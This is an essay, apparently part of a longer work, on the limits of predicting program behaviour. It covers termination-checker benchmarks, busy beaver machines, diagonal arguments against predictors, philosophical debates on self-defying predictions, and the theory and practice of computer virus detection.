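The results of SV-COMP (2026) depended heavily on the choice of programs. The main termination category had 2,146 valid tasks. Two smaller categories used code from widely deployed software, namely drivers from the Linux operating system and uthash, a small library for storing and looking up data.

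| Termination tasks in 2026 | Number | Maximum score | PROTON | UAutomizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main category | 2,146 | 3,734 | 3,368 | 2,616 |
| Linux drivers | 215 | 257 | 37 | 201 |
| uthash | 32 | 64 | 54 | 0 |

PROTON won the main category with 90% of the maximum score but got 14% on the drivers. UAutomizer did well on the drivers but scored zero on uthash. Valmari's point that no instance is hard for every tester matters in practice here, because a user with both tools would do far better than a user with only one. The language models' scores come only from the main category, so they may not carry over to drivers.

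Anyone can contribute tasks to the competition's public repository, as Beyer and Strejček (2026) explain in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*. During a training phase, teams see their tools' results on these tasks and fix bugs. The organisers freeze the tasks only about two weeks before this phase ends, so a high score partly reflects tuning to the programs in the test.

A more serious problem is that every task includes its expected result. Somebody must know whether a program stops before it can become a task, so the competition excludes programs for which nobody can determine this. Because the scores only measure how often a tool finds an answer that people already have, we can't use them to estimate how often nobody can tell whether real software stops.

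The selection may also make the tasks harder than everyday code, because researchers deliberately include programs with bugs and have little reason to contribute common code such as a loop that goes through a list once. The rate of hard instances in deployed software could therefore be lower or higher than these results suggest. The results do support Vardi's view of programs whose authors or testers understand why the programs stop. Neither these results nor Terminator's record bears on prediction feedback.

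### Hard cases that nobody designed

The busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962, shows that intrinsically hard programs need not be long or artificial, which removes one possible support for the rarity view. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states takes when it starts on a blank tape, infinite in both directions.

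If we knew BB(n), we could settle halting for every n-state machine on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never halt. A program that computed BB(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. But we do know some individual values: BB(2) is 6, BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), by an online community called the bbchallenge Collaboration, proves that BB(5) is 47,176,870. This required showing that every five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. The proof uses deciders, programs that each recognise a kind of endless behaviour, and the proof checker Coq verified the whole argument. Machines with up to five states are therefore no longer hard instances when started on a blank tape.

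There are 2.32 × 10¹⁷ six-state machines. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports that 1,094 of them were still unresolved in August 2026. Each of these represents many equivalent machines, with states renamed or left and right swapped. Even with a few thousand equivalents for each, the unresolved machines make up less than one in ten billion of the total, so by a simple count, hard instances are extremely rare at this size.

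But some of the holdouts are Cryptids, the community's name for machines whose behaviour is completely described by a simple mathematical rule, but whose halting is an unsolved problem that looks difficult. The best-known six-state example is Antihydra. Its rule starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. A counter starts at zero, goes up by 2 for each even number and goes down by 1 for each odd number. Antihydra halts if the counter ever drops below zero. After the eight numbers above, the counter is at 10.

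If odd and even numbers appear about equally often, the counter rises by half a point per number on average. In a random model of this kind, each extra point on the counter multiplies the chance of ever falling below zero by about 0.62. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* puts the chance that Antihydra ever halts at less than 10 to the power −200,000,000, which corresponds to a counter of almost a billion. Nobody seriously expects Antihydra to halt, but no one has been able to prove that it won't, because the numbers aren't random and no known theorem rules out a very long run of odd ones.

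The rule resembles the Collatz loop in that the next step depends on whether a number is odd or even. Such rules are common among small machines that run for a long time. In *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), Pascal Michel found that for nearly all the record-holding machines he analysed, determining which inputs they halt on depends on an open Collatz-like problem. The five-state champion, for example, halts on a blank tape, but in 2021 nobody knew whether it halts on every tape.

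The bbchallenge wiki's *Cryptids* page separates machines "discovered in the wild" from machines that someone constructed to encode a known problem. Antihydra and the other six-state Cryptids belong to the first group. They turned up in a search through all the small machines, and nobody designed them to be hard. None contains a copy of a tester. Their hardness is intrinsic, even though each machine's instruction table has only twelve entries.

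Dos Santos and colleagues built an AI system that looks for such rules. It runs a machine for five million steps, and a language model then writes a short program to predict how the tape changes, tests it and tries to prove it correct in the proof checker Lean. The system found and proved exact rules for eleven holdouts that nobody had analysed before. The community had recognised 18 six-state Cryptids by August 2026, and these eleven may join them. The rules turn the question of whether each machine halts into a question about arithmetic, but they don't answer it.

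### The Riemann machine

People can also build hard cases deliberately, as with the Goldbach program. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it has consequences for how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 2016 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Three announcements*, presented a 744-state machine that he had built with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear and that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) describes an earlier version with 5,372 states. By October 2026 the smallest known version had 95 states, according to the bbchallenge wiki.

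Knowing BB(744) would have settled the Riemann Hypothesis in principle, but nobody could run a machine for that many steps. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, implies that the Riemann machines never halt. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after several independent proof checkers had accepted it.

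People can now give their testers a new theorem, although the machines themselves did not change that day. Each of Valmari's patches settles a single instance, whereas the theorem covers every machine, of any size, that anyone can show to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so their forecast for the machine was correct, but they lacked a proof, as GPT-5 did for many of its verdicts.

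In 1965 James Randels described a machine of fewer than 400 states that would halt only if Fermat's Last Theorem was false, and Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof of the theorem showed that the machine never halts. AI is now speeding up the work of settling such cases. Dos Santos and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 proved that hundreds of unresolved programs in FRACTRAN, a language whose programs are lists of fractions, never halt. Those proofs resolved the remaining programs of size 21 and left only one family unresolved at size 22.

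This method will fail for some machines. One with 215 states halts if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, contains a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that no proof from those axioms can show it. Stronger axioms would settle whether this machine halts, but the same construction would then produce another machine that they couldn't settle. Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC can't even determine BB(20). It is pure speculation whether any six-state machine is that hard.

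### When it matters to an agent

An agent usually needs to know whether a program will finish before some deadline, and it can find out by running the program until then. It rarely needs to know whether the program runs forever. If Antihydra halts, the number of steps it takes has hundreds of millions of digits, so no physical computer running it step by step will ever reach the last one. An agent that assumes Antihydra runs forever will therefore never be harmed by that assumption, even if it is false.

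Probabilities also help where proofs are missing, though not always. The bbchallenge wiki lists one six-state Cryptid with an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of settling into an endless repeating pattern. Those odds are nearly even, and a better forecast would take new mathematics. Few agents, however, have anything at stake in whether that machine eventually halts.

Agents that have to guarantee something can't just guess. If a prover can't determine whether a loop in an aircraft's control software terminates, the engineers can rewrite the loop, or add a counter that stops it after a million passes, which makes termination trivial to prove. Programmers who want their code verified can usually design hard cases away with some extra work, but malware writers have no wish to make their code easier to analyze.

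Research is the clearest case where agents can't avoid hard instances, because an agent deciding whether to keep searching for a counterexample faces the open problem itself. Anyone who had started a program to search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would still be waiting for it to halt.

Experience can mislead an agent here too, because a forecaster that learns only from a machine's past can predict it perfectly for billions of steps without learning what would make it halt. The rule that the DeepMind system first inferred from Antihydra's run had no halting case, because the machine had never come near one. The system found the missing case only by setting up tapes that Antihydra had not produced and running the machine on them.

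If we set a deadline, we can always determine whether a program halts before it, but doing so may take a lot of computation. Antihydra's rules allow us to skip ahead by enormous numbers of steps. Other programs may offer no such shortcut, and then learning what they do in a trillion steps takes about a trillion steps of computation.

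## Predicting a program that has as much computing power as the predictor

Running a program until a deadline shows whether it stops in time, but the answer comes too late for a predictor that must act before the run ends. When resources are bounded, the dispute is about whether a predictor can work out what a program will do using less computation than running it would take.

### A contrary program with a deadline

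In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. The proof is essentially Turing's argument with a clock added, and it implies that no fast predictor is right about every program.

Suppose F predicts whether a given program prints 1 within two million steps, and always returns its answer within one million. We can write a contrary program C that runs F on C's own text, prints 0 if F returns "yes", and prints 1 if F returns "no". C needs at most one million steps to run F and perhaps 1,000 more to obtain the text and reverse the answer, so it finishes within the two million steps and F is wrong about it.

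A slower predictor avoids this problem. Let S run the given program for two million steps and return what it observes. Counting the steps and looking up each instruction takes extra work, so suppose S needs five steps for each step it simulates. A contrary program built around S is still running S when the deadline passes, so it has printed nothing and S's "no" is correct.

| Predictor | Steps the predictor takes | Steps its contrary program needs | Result at the deadline of 2,000,000 steps |
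|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | The contrary program has finished, and F is wrong |
| S | 10,000,000 | 10,001,000 | The contrary program has run out of time, and S is right |

In general, a contrary program needs only the predictor's running time plus a small overhead. A predictor that is right about every program with a given deadline must therefore take nearly as many steps as the deadline allows, at least for some programs.

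S is useful only to someone with a faster computer. On a machine ten times as fast as the one that runs the contrary program, S returns its answer in half the time the program has. On an equally fast machine, S takes five times as long as the program has. So bounding resources removes the obstacle for a predictor that is sufficiently faster than its target, but not for one with only as much computing power as its target.

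The theorem is about the hardest programs to predict, not typical ones. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd applies it to decisions with a time limit, such as that of a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee. He concludes that any general method of predicting such decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions do, and suggests that this is why people feel free. He also claims that predicting a decision takes, on average, at least as much effort as making it. The theorem doesn't support that claim because it doesn't cover averages, and some decisions take much less effort to predict than to make. For example, if a committee discusses every application for three hours and then rejects it, we can predict its decisions in a second.

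### Wrong on every bit

In the worst case, a computable predictor is wrong every time. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows this for predictors that see the bits of a sequence so far and guess the next one. For any such computable predictor, Legg constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. The first bit is the opposite of what it guesses before seeing anything, the second is the opposite of what it guesses after seeing the first, and so on. Random guessing would get about half the bits right on average.

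One simple predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. A program can make it fail by computing each guess and outputting the opposite bit. The predictor first guesses 0, so the program outputs 1. It then guesses 1, so the program outputs 0. The bits are now tied again, so the cycle repeats. The program outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and the predictor is wrong every time even though the pattern is very simple.

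Adding a few lines that reverse the predictor's output turns it into a program that generates the contrary sequence. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program for it. The contrary sequence is therefore at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the predictor, however large the predictor is.

This rules out a simple predictor that learns every simple sequence, where learning a sequence means making only finitely many errors on it. To learn every sequence of complexity up to n, a predictor must have a complexity of about n or more. Predictors of roughly that complexity exist, but we may be unable to identify them. For any reasonable set of axioms, there is a limit on n, which Legg puts at around 1,000 bits. Above that limit, nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n.

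Limits on time or memory don't change the argument, because reversing one bit takes almost no computation. If a predictor spends a million steps on each guess, computing its contrary sequence takes only slightly more than a million steps per bit. Randomised guesses don't help much, because the sequence can always continue with the bit that the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does no better than chance.

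These results still leave room for the rarity view. Another simple predictor, which always guesses the opposite of the last bit, gets the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 right. Very crude predictors can meet their contrary sequence by accident, since many things in nature alternate. But the contrary sequence of a complicated predictor contains, in effect, a copy of that predictor, which natural processes such as tides and heartbeats don't contain. Meeting that sequence would take a remarkable coincidence, unless whatever produces it has access to the predictor.

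### What a lead in computing power buys

A limit on computing time helps the predictor if it applies only to the sequence. Legg describes a single short program that learns every sequence whose nth bit can be computed within 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, discards those whose output doesn't match the bits so far, and guesses the next bit that the first remaining program on its list outputs. Only finitely many programs come before one that generates the sequence, and each can cause at most one wrong guess, because a wrong guess rules it out. The errors therefore eventually end.

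A limit of 2ⁿ steps excludes almost nothing. Bill Hibbard points out that for n above 400 it exceeds 10¹²⁰, an estimate of all the operations the universe has performed, so in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* he accepts Legg's program as a universal predictor for the physical world. But nobody could run the program for long. After 20 bits it has to run two million programs for two million steps each, over four trillion steps in all, and each further bit quadruples the work. Its contrary sequence takes even longer to generate, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

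Hibbard then treats prediction as a contest between a predictor and an evader. In each round, both output a 0 or a 1, and each knows the other's outputs from earlier rounds. The predictor wins if the bits match, and the evader wins if they differ. The roles are symmetrical, because flipping each bit a good predictor outputs makes it a good evader.

Hibbard proves that, for any computable time limit, some predictor eventually wins every round against any evader that keeps to the limit, and some evader eventually does the same against any predictor that keeps to it. Both winners simulate all possible opponents, as Legg's program does, so they need far more time than their opponents have. Hibbard therefore regards the game as an arms race in computing power. A player that makes truly random choices wins half the rounds whatever the opponent does, but one that uses a pseudo-random number generator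 loses to an opponent with enough computing power to predict the generator's output.

Hibbard also ran the game between small programs that used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour. A player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player ended up with all the table space and kept it, though more frequent random choices stabilised the game. The rule that winners gain space pushes the game towards a monopoly, so the experiment is weaker evidence about contests in which the winner's resources stay the same.

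*Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, July 2026) gives a predictor an advantage over a much better-defined class of competing predictors, the primitive-recursive programs. In these programs, every loop has a maximum number of passes that is fixed before the loop starts. They always halt, and a computer can list them all. Any program that finishes within 2ⁿ steps on inputs of length n can be written in this form, so the class includes practically every forecasting method in use.

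Leshem's "superpredictor" is a weighted average of these forecasters. They join the average one at a time, at longer and longer intervals, and a forecaster's weight shrinks as its errors accumulate. On every sequence, the superpredictor's long-run error rate is no higher than that of any forecaster in the class. After N bits, it has made at most about 2ᵉ more errors than forecaster number e, plus a term that grows in proportion to the square root of N.

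The guarantee is weak in practice because, for forecaster number 100, 2ᵉ is about 10³⁰, more bits than anyone will ever collect. Leshem notes that the same method works for smaller classes, such as programs with an explicit polynomial time limit, which would make it more feasible.

By the same diagonal argument, the superpredictor can't itself be primitive-recursive. If it were, its contrary sequence would be too, and some forecaster in the class would predict that sequence perfectly while the superpredictor kept failing. For the same reason, no computable predictor can do as well as every other computable predictor on every sequence. Leshem shows that every computable predictor has a sequence on which its expected error rate is at least a third, while another computable predictor gets every bit right.

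The guarantee is also only relative to the other forecasters in the class. An opponent with enough computing power to run the superpredictor could always choose the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The superpredictor would then be wrong about half the time or more. The guarantee would still hold, because no forecaster in the class would do better on the same bits in the long run, but it would be of little use to someone who needs to know what the opponent will do next.

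### Whether both sides can finish

Philosophers argued about a similar contest in the 1960s, with people in place of programs. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, claimed that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if the predictor has perfect knowledge and keeps the prediction secret. The argument has three premises:

- The subject chooses rationally between at least two options.
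- The subject cares more about falsifying the prediction than about which option they end up with.
- The subject knows the predictor's data and can work out what follows from it before having to choose.

Suppose the data imply that the subject will turn left. The subject works this out too, and turns right. Since the data implied something false, they can't all have been true. True data therefore never imply any prediction of this choice. Keeping the prediction secret makes no difference, because the subject can work it out without being told.

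Scriven uses an experiment on himself to argue that a person could defy a prediction even if it were based on complete knowledge of them. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is one in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that complete knowledge would have produced.

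The experiment shows that people can defy a prediction they hear, but not that they can work out one that nobody tells them, which the rest of the argument requires. Lewis and Richardson attacked this step in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They point out that the argument works only if both sides have time to finish their calculations. If the predictor doesn't finish, its failure shows only that this predictor was too weak. If the subject, whom they call the avoider, doesn't finish, the subject doesn't know which prediction to defy. Scriven assumes that some pair of computing budgets would let both finish, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe this.

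The step counts from the time hierarchy theorem suggest that they are right. An avoider that runs the predictor takes longer than the predictor because of overhead, and a predictor that runs the avoider likewise takes longer than the avoider. The two programs cannot both do this and finish, since each would have to take longer than the other. A predictor that takes a shortcut may leave the avoider enough time to finish, as F does, but then its prediction is wrong.

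The remaining question is who has more computing power. For any avoider there could be a predictor powerful enough to predict it, and for any predictor there could be an avoider powerful enough to escape. Whoever chooses second therefore has the advantage, as with testers and hard instances. Lewis and Richardson accept both claims but deny that a single avoider could escape every possible predictor, which is the conclusion Scriven wanted. Unlimited time wouldn't help the avoider, because the predictor could have it too, and then neither would ever finish.

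This reply refutes the claim that some choices are unpredictable in principle. It is less helpful to someone using a particular predictor, because that predictor's computing budget is usually fixed before it encounters the avoiders.

*On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, by the physicist David Wolpert, proves a related result about physical computers of any kind, including infinitely fast ones. No computer can correctly predict every system ahead of time if another computer as powerful as it could exist somewhere in the universe. The proof is a version of the liar paradox. In simplified form, we ask computer A what computer B will output, and we ask B for the opposite of what A will output. If both were right, their outputs would be both the same and different. So two computers can't both be infallible, though one may be right on any given occasion.

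An avoider needs computing power, but Scriven's third premise also requires it to know the predictor's data, and real predictors often have private information. Scriven thinks this advantage tends not to last, because other observers can learn the same things. Using secret data also sacrifices later successes, because it risks revealing that the predictor has them. He therefore advises a side with such data in a war to save them until they can bring a very large gain.

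### When the target receives the prediction

Relative computing power doesn't matter if the predictor has to reveal its prediction to the program. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will turn on, and it turns on the other. The box does almost no computing and needs no information about how the predictor works.

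Ismael argues that the obstacle is causal order. The prediction comes before the light and helps to determine it, so no amount of information, time or computing power would let the predictor succeed. Lewis and Richardson's objection doesn't apply, because the box always has time to finish. The predictor would have to take into account its own prediction, then the revised prediction, and so on, without ever reaching one that stays correct once the box responds to it. The same box is trivial to predict if the predictor keeps the prediction to itself or someone else supplies the box's input.

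Ismael also criticises Lloyd's explanation of why people feel free. Even if someone found a quick way to simulate their own decision in advance, they could look at the result and decide otherwise, so how much computing the simulation takes doesn't matter. This is a good objection when the person sees the result and is inclined to defy it. But someone who foresees that they will order the soup, and then orders it, has predicted their own decision.

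If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time fix everything that happens later, so it seems that a predictor that knows both should get the box's light right. Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that a predictor outside the universe could do so, because the box could not react to its prediction. The difficulty arises only for a predictor inside the universe, as every embedded agent is.

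Imprecise measurement can't be the whole explanation for the failure. Dorst notes that we could easily build the box to tolerate small errors, for example by having it turn on the green light whenever a lever is anywhere within a certain range. An approximate predictor would know enough to predict such a box, but it would still fail once it revealed its prediction, and more detail wouldn't help.

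Ismael's explanation is instead that nothing travels faster than light, so influences that will reach the box by the time it acts may not yet have reached the predictor, and nobody inside the universe ever knows the universe's complete state. Dorst finds this inadequate and prefers the view that laws of nature merely summarise everything that happens, including what the box does. He reports that others think the logical impossibility needs no further explanation, just as nobody asks for one after reading Turing's proof. They all accept that the box defeats a revealed prediction.

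In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell separates the assumptions that lead to trouble. Askell imagines researchers with a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy. One test subject, Bob, refuses to do anything the machine gives a probability of 50% or more, and does anything it gives a lower probability. The machine is 99% accurate about Bob too, as long as he doesn't see its predictions. The researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do after seeing a prediction.

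Three assumptions can't all be true: that the machine predicts every process accurately, that Bob sees its prediction about him, and that he always defies a prediction he sees. In the halting problem, we give up accurate prediction. In the story of the time traveller who tries to kill his grandfather, most people give up the assumption of defiance and conclude that something will stop him. Askell thinks it might be reasonable to do the same when Bob predicts himself, if between deciding and acting he can't avoid forming an accurate belief about what he will do. This is much less plausible when the prediction comes from someone else.

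Askell concludes that free agents are not always predictable, but that this may not be very worrying. The failures occur only where a prediction causally affects the event it is about, and it isn't surprising that such events are hard to predict. That is reassuring if these cases are unusual or easy to avoid. However, the machine's 99% record in the example came entirely from people who hadn't seen its predictions, so it doesn't show how well the machine will do with people who have.

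Ismael suggests that the effect of our predictions on what we predict matters much more in some subjects than in others. We can ignore it when we forecast the tides in New Zealand or the evolution of the cosmos, but not when we forecast elections or share prices.

### When the obstacle applies

The obstacle applies when the target can obtain or compute the prediction in time to act on it, and has a reason to defy it. A storm can't obtain or compute its forecast and has no reason to defy it. A friend who hears that we expect them at eight has the prediction but usually no reason to defy it. A rival may have a reason to defy the prediction, but can't compute it in time if they lack the predictor's data or are too slow to run a copy of the predictor. Two agents that model each other can each be in the rival's position.

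The condition explains why bounding resources gives mixed results. A bound can help the predictor by leaving the target too little time to compute the prediction, but it doesn't help if the target is given the prediction.

Predictors can sometimes escape the condition by keeping their predictions secret, using private data or having much more computing power than their targets. These defences conflict with the way people use predictors. Many predictions are useful only if someone acts on them, and a rival can often infer the prediction from the action. A predictor that handles millions of cases a day must also use little computing power on each one. A bank's fraud check, for example, may have a fraction of a second to approve a payment. A thief with a copy of it could test thousands of variations of a payment in an afternoon and submit only one that the check approves. A slow predictor like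 S would be much harder to exploit in this way, but it would be too slow for customers.

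## Computer virus detection as a test of the two views

Antivirus software is designed to predict whether a program will do harm. People who write malware, or harmful software, want that prediction to be wrong, and they can buy the antivirus software and run it as often as they like. Feedback can defeat a predictor when an opponent can obtain the prediction and has a reason to defy it, and malware meets both conditions.

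### Cohen's contradictory virus

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student, spent eight hours writing a program that spread by copying itself into other programs. In five test attacks that the administrators of a Unix computer had permitted, it gave him full control of the machine in under half an hour on average. His proof that no program can reliably detect such viruses appeared in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and again in *Computer Viruses* (1987).

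Cohen defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The definition doesn't mention harm, so a program that asks for permission and then compresses other programs to save disk space is a virus if it also copies itself into them. So is a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable code, when it compiles a new version of itself.

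Suppose a detector D returns "yes" for every virus and "no" for every other program. Cohen's contradictory virus, CV, runs D on CV. If D returns "yes", CV infects nothing. If D returns "no", CV infects another program. D is wrong either way. CV is Strachey's contrary program with infecting in place of stopping.

The proof assumes that D always returns an answer, that it never errs, and that CV has a copy of D and enough time to run it to completion. If D may return "I don't know", CV can also infect when it gets that reply, so D makes no error but misses a virus. If D exists only on the antivirus company's own computers, CV can't run it there unnoticed.

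The argument also tacitly assumes that the detector is not itself a virus. Franz Steinparz pointed this out in 1991, as Selçuk, Orhan and Batur recount in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*. If running D infects a program, then CV becomes a virus by running D, and "yes" is the right answer.

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) avoids this gap with a different proof, which uses the method behind Rice's theorem. For any program P, a program that runs P and then infects a file is a virus if and only if P stops. So that P itself infects nothing, the combined program redirects everything P writes to temporary copies of files.

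Evans's virus relies on intrinsic hardness and never consults a detector, unlike Cohen's, which relies on prediction feedback. Evans's construction has a counterpart in real malware, which often hides its harmful part behind a trigger, such as a date or a command sent over the network. The trigger could in theory be any computation, but real triggers seem to be simpler. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool called MineSweeper, which found the trigger in every piece of real malware its developers tried it on, in 2 to 28 minutes. It is not guaranteed to succeed on other malware.

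### A virus with no error-free detector

Cohen believed that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected", because once we have a particular virus, we can write a detector that looks for it. In 2000 David Chess and Steve White of IBM showed that this fails for some viruses that rewrite themselves. Juan Tapiador's blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (3OHA, 2024) sets out their argument.

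Chess and White treat a virus as a family of programs, each of which can eventually produce all the others. The programs in the family W differ only in one subroutine, a part of the program that takes a text and returns "yes" or "no". When a program in W runs, it calls its subroutine on its own text. If the result is "yes", the program exits without doing anything. Otherwise it replaces the subroutine with a random program and spreads the altered copy.

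Now take any detector C for W, and consider the program s whose subroutine is C. If C returns "yes" for s, then s exits and never spreads, so it isn't a virus and C has raised a false alarm. If C returns "no", then s spreads, and C has missed a virus. Every detector for W therefore makes at least one error, "even if you have a copy of the virus in hand", as Chess and White put it. Selçuk and colleagues add that the argument still works if the detector may return either answer for programs infected with some other virus.

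This doesn't contradict Valmari's result that no single program is hard for every tester, because W is an infinite family and a different member defeats each detector. Cohen's remark is still true of a virus that always has the same text.

W is a much smaller problem for virus detection than the proof might suggest. A detector could flag every program that contains W's fixed part, whatever the subroutine. It would catch every member that spreads, and its only false alarms would be inert programs that contain the rest of the virus. Nobody would need those programs, so the theorem still allows a detector whose errors are harmless, although it rules out one that makes no errors.

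### What changes when viruses are finite

Real computers lack the unlimited memory and time of Turing machines. In *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection*, Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns call the usual undetectability results "too pessimistic" for this kind of reason. They also object that a lone Turing machine has no other programs to infect and no user whose expectations a program could violate.

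Finite viruses can still be hard to detect. A scanner can find a virus with a fixed text in a number of steps proportional to the length of the file, but many viruses change their text as they spread. Spinellis (2003) proves in *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete* that recognising the descendants of such a virus can be as hard as the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. No known method solves every case of that problem quickly, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for thousands of others.

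Spinellis's virus carries a formula with N variables, a counter that starts at 0, and a flag that starts as "false". Each new copy reads the counter as one choice of values for the variables. If that choice makes the formula true, the copy permanently sets the flag to "true". Each copy also raises the counter by one. After 2ᴺ generations, the copies have tried every choice.

For the formula "(a or b) and not a", this takes four generations. The formula is true only when a is false and b is true, so the fourth copy has the flag "true". In general, a program with the flag "true" and the counter at 2ᴺ is a descendant of the original virus if and only if the formula can be made true. A detector that could always identify descendants quickly would therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

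The proof concerns a copy of the virus that will rarely exist. With 100 variables, it appears after 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) generations, so no user will ever have it on their computer. Spinellis also points out that a "good-enough" detector could report every program that contains the right formula, whatever the values of its flag and counter. This detector would run in linear time. Strictly speaking, it would raise some false alarms, but users would probably tolerate them.

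Bueno, Compton and colleagues (2013) reach a similar result about packed programs in *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which restores its original code when it runs. This changes the program's text without changing what it does. In the paper, a program counts as unpacking if it ever executes something that was stored as data or alters its own instructions.

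A proof like Evans's shows that, with unlimited memory, no method can always tell whether a program will unpack. But if memory is limited, the program has only finitely many states, and we can run it for more steps than there are states. If it hasn't unpacked by then, it must have repeated a state, so it will never unpack. Repeating this for every input up to a given length settles the question.

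The number of states makes this method useless in practice. Even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible memory states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Bueno and colleagues therefore also limit time and ask whether any input makes the program unpack within t steps, which is an NP-complete problem.

Bueno and colleagues regard that as good news, because people who check hardware designs have made great progress on problems of this kind. Their tools could handle designs with about 16 one-bit memory elements in the early 1980s and about 5,000 by the time of the paper. Bueno and colleagues imagine an antivirus program that analyses a downloaded file for a minute or two and then guarantees that the file won't unpack in the next six months.

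The time hierarchy theorem limits what such a product could do. A contrary program could run the two-minute analysis on itself and unpack immediately afterwards if the result was a guarantee that it wouldn't. So a reliable product would have to return "I don't know" for some programs. That would be a minor nuisance if it happened only with contrary programs, but the theorem doesn't settle whether it would also happen with large, ordinary software, where it would be a serious problem. Even a perfect answer about unpacking wouldn't show whether a program is malware, because many harmless programs also unpack themselves, for example to save space.

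### How defenders change the question

Cohen suggested in 1984 that defenders should accept some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others. Evans notes that either kind of error is easy to avoid if the other is ignored, since a detector that always returns "no" never raises a false alarm and one that always returns "yes" never misses a virus. Antivirus companies choose something in between, depending on how many false alarms their customers will put up with.

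Defenders can also run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do real damage, and watch what it does. This replaces the question of whether the program will ever do harm with whether it does harm in the next few minutes, which observation can answer. A contrary program that simulated the whole sandbox would run out of time, like the one built around the slow predictor S. But users run programs for much longer than a few minutes, and a program may behave differently when someone is watching. Thimbleby and colleagues mention that some viruses of the 1990s could already detect certain kinds of analysis.

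If the program stays confined while people use it, nobody has to predict its behaviour. The computer checks each action as the program attempts it and blocks the ones that aren't allowed. A contrary program gains nothing from knowing the rules, because they apply to its actions, not to a prediction of them. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a defence that disrupts harmful behaviour in this way couldn't be perfect, if someone could define harmful behaviour precisely.

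Defining malware is a serious obstacle to detecting it. A program that replaces the advertisements on web pages may be malware, or it may be an ad blocker that the user wanted. A programmer who recompiles system files does much the same thing as an intruder who replaces them. Thimbleby and colleagues conclude that purely technical criteria can hardly separate malicious from legitimate activity, because the difference lies in what people intend. This difficulty does not come from self-reference, and perfectly predicting what programs do would not remove it.

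Other defences rely on where a program comes from instead of how it behaves. A reputation system checks how many computers already have a file and how long it has been in circulation. This works against malware that changes its text with every copy, because each new version has no history and so looks suspicious. New software from an honest but unknown developer looks suspicious too. Digital signatures let a computer check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. This check is easy, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover it because it concerns the program's text. But a signature shows only who vouches for the program, so the user has to trust the signer.

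The strictest approach is to run only programs on an approved list. The computer then doesn't have to recognise malware, although whoever compiles the list still has to judge each program. One weakness is that an approved program may treat data as instructions. Cohen observes that anyone can write a virus in a language such as Basic, even if the Basic interpreter never changes, so the list would also have to cover everything that approved programs can interpret. He concludes that the only provably safe policy is "isolationism", or sharing nothing, and that most people would find it unacceptable.

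### What the test results measure

AV-TEST's *Malware*, a statistics page from a German testing lab, lists over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. This figure may be out of date, since an AV-TEST page archived in April 2022 has the same one. The security company Kaspersky detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than in 2024, according to The Daily Star's *Half a million malicious files detected per day in 2025*.

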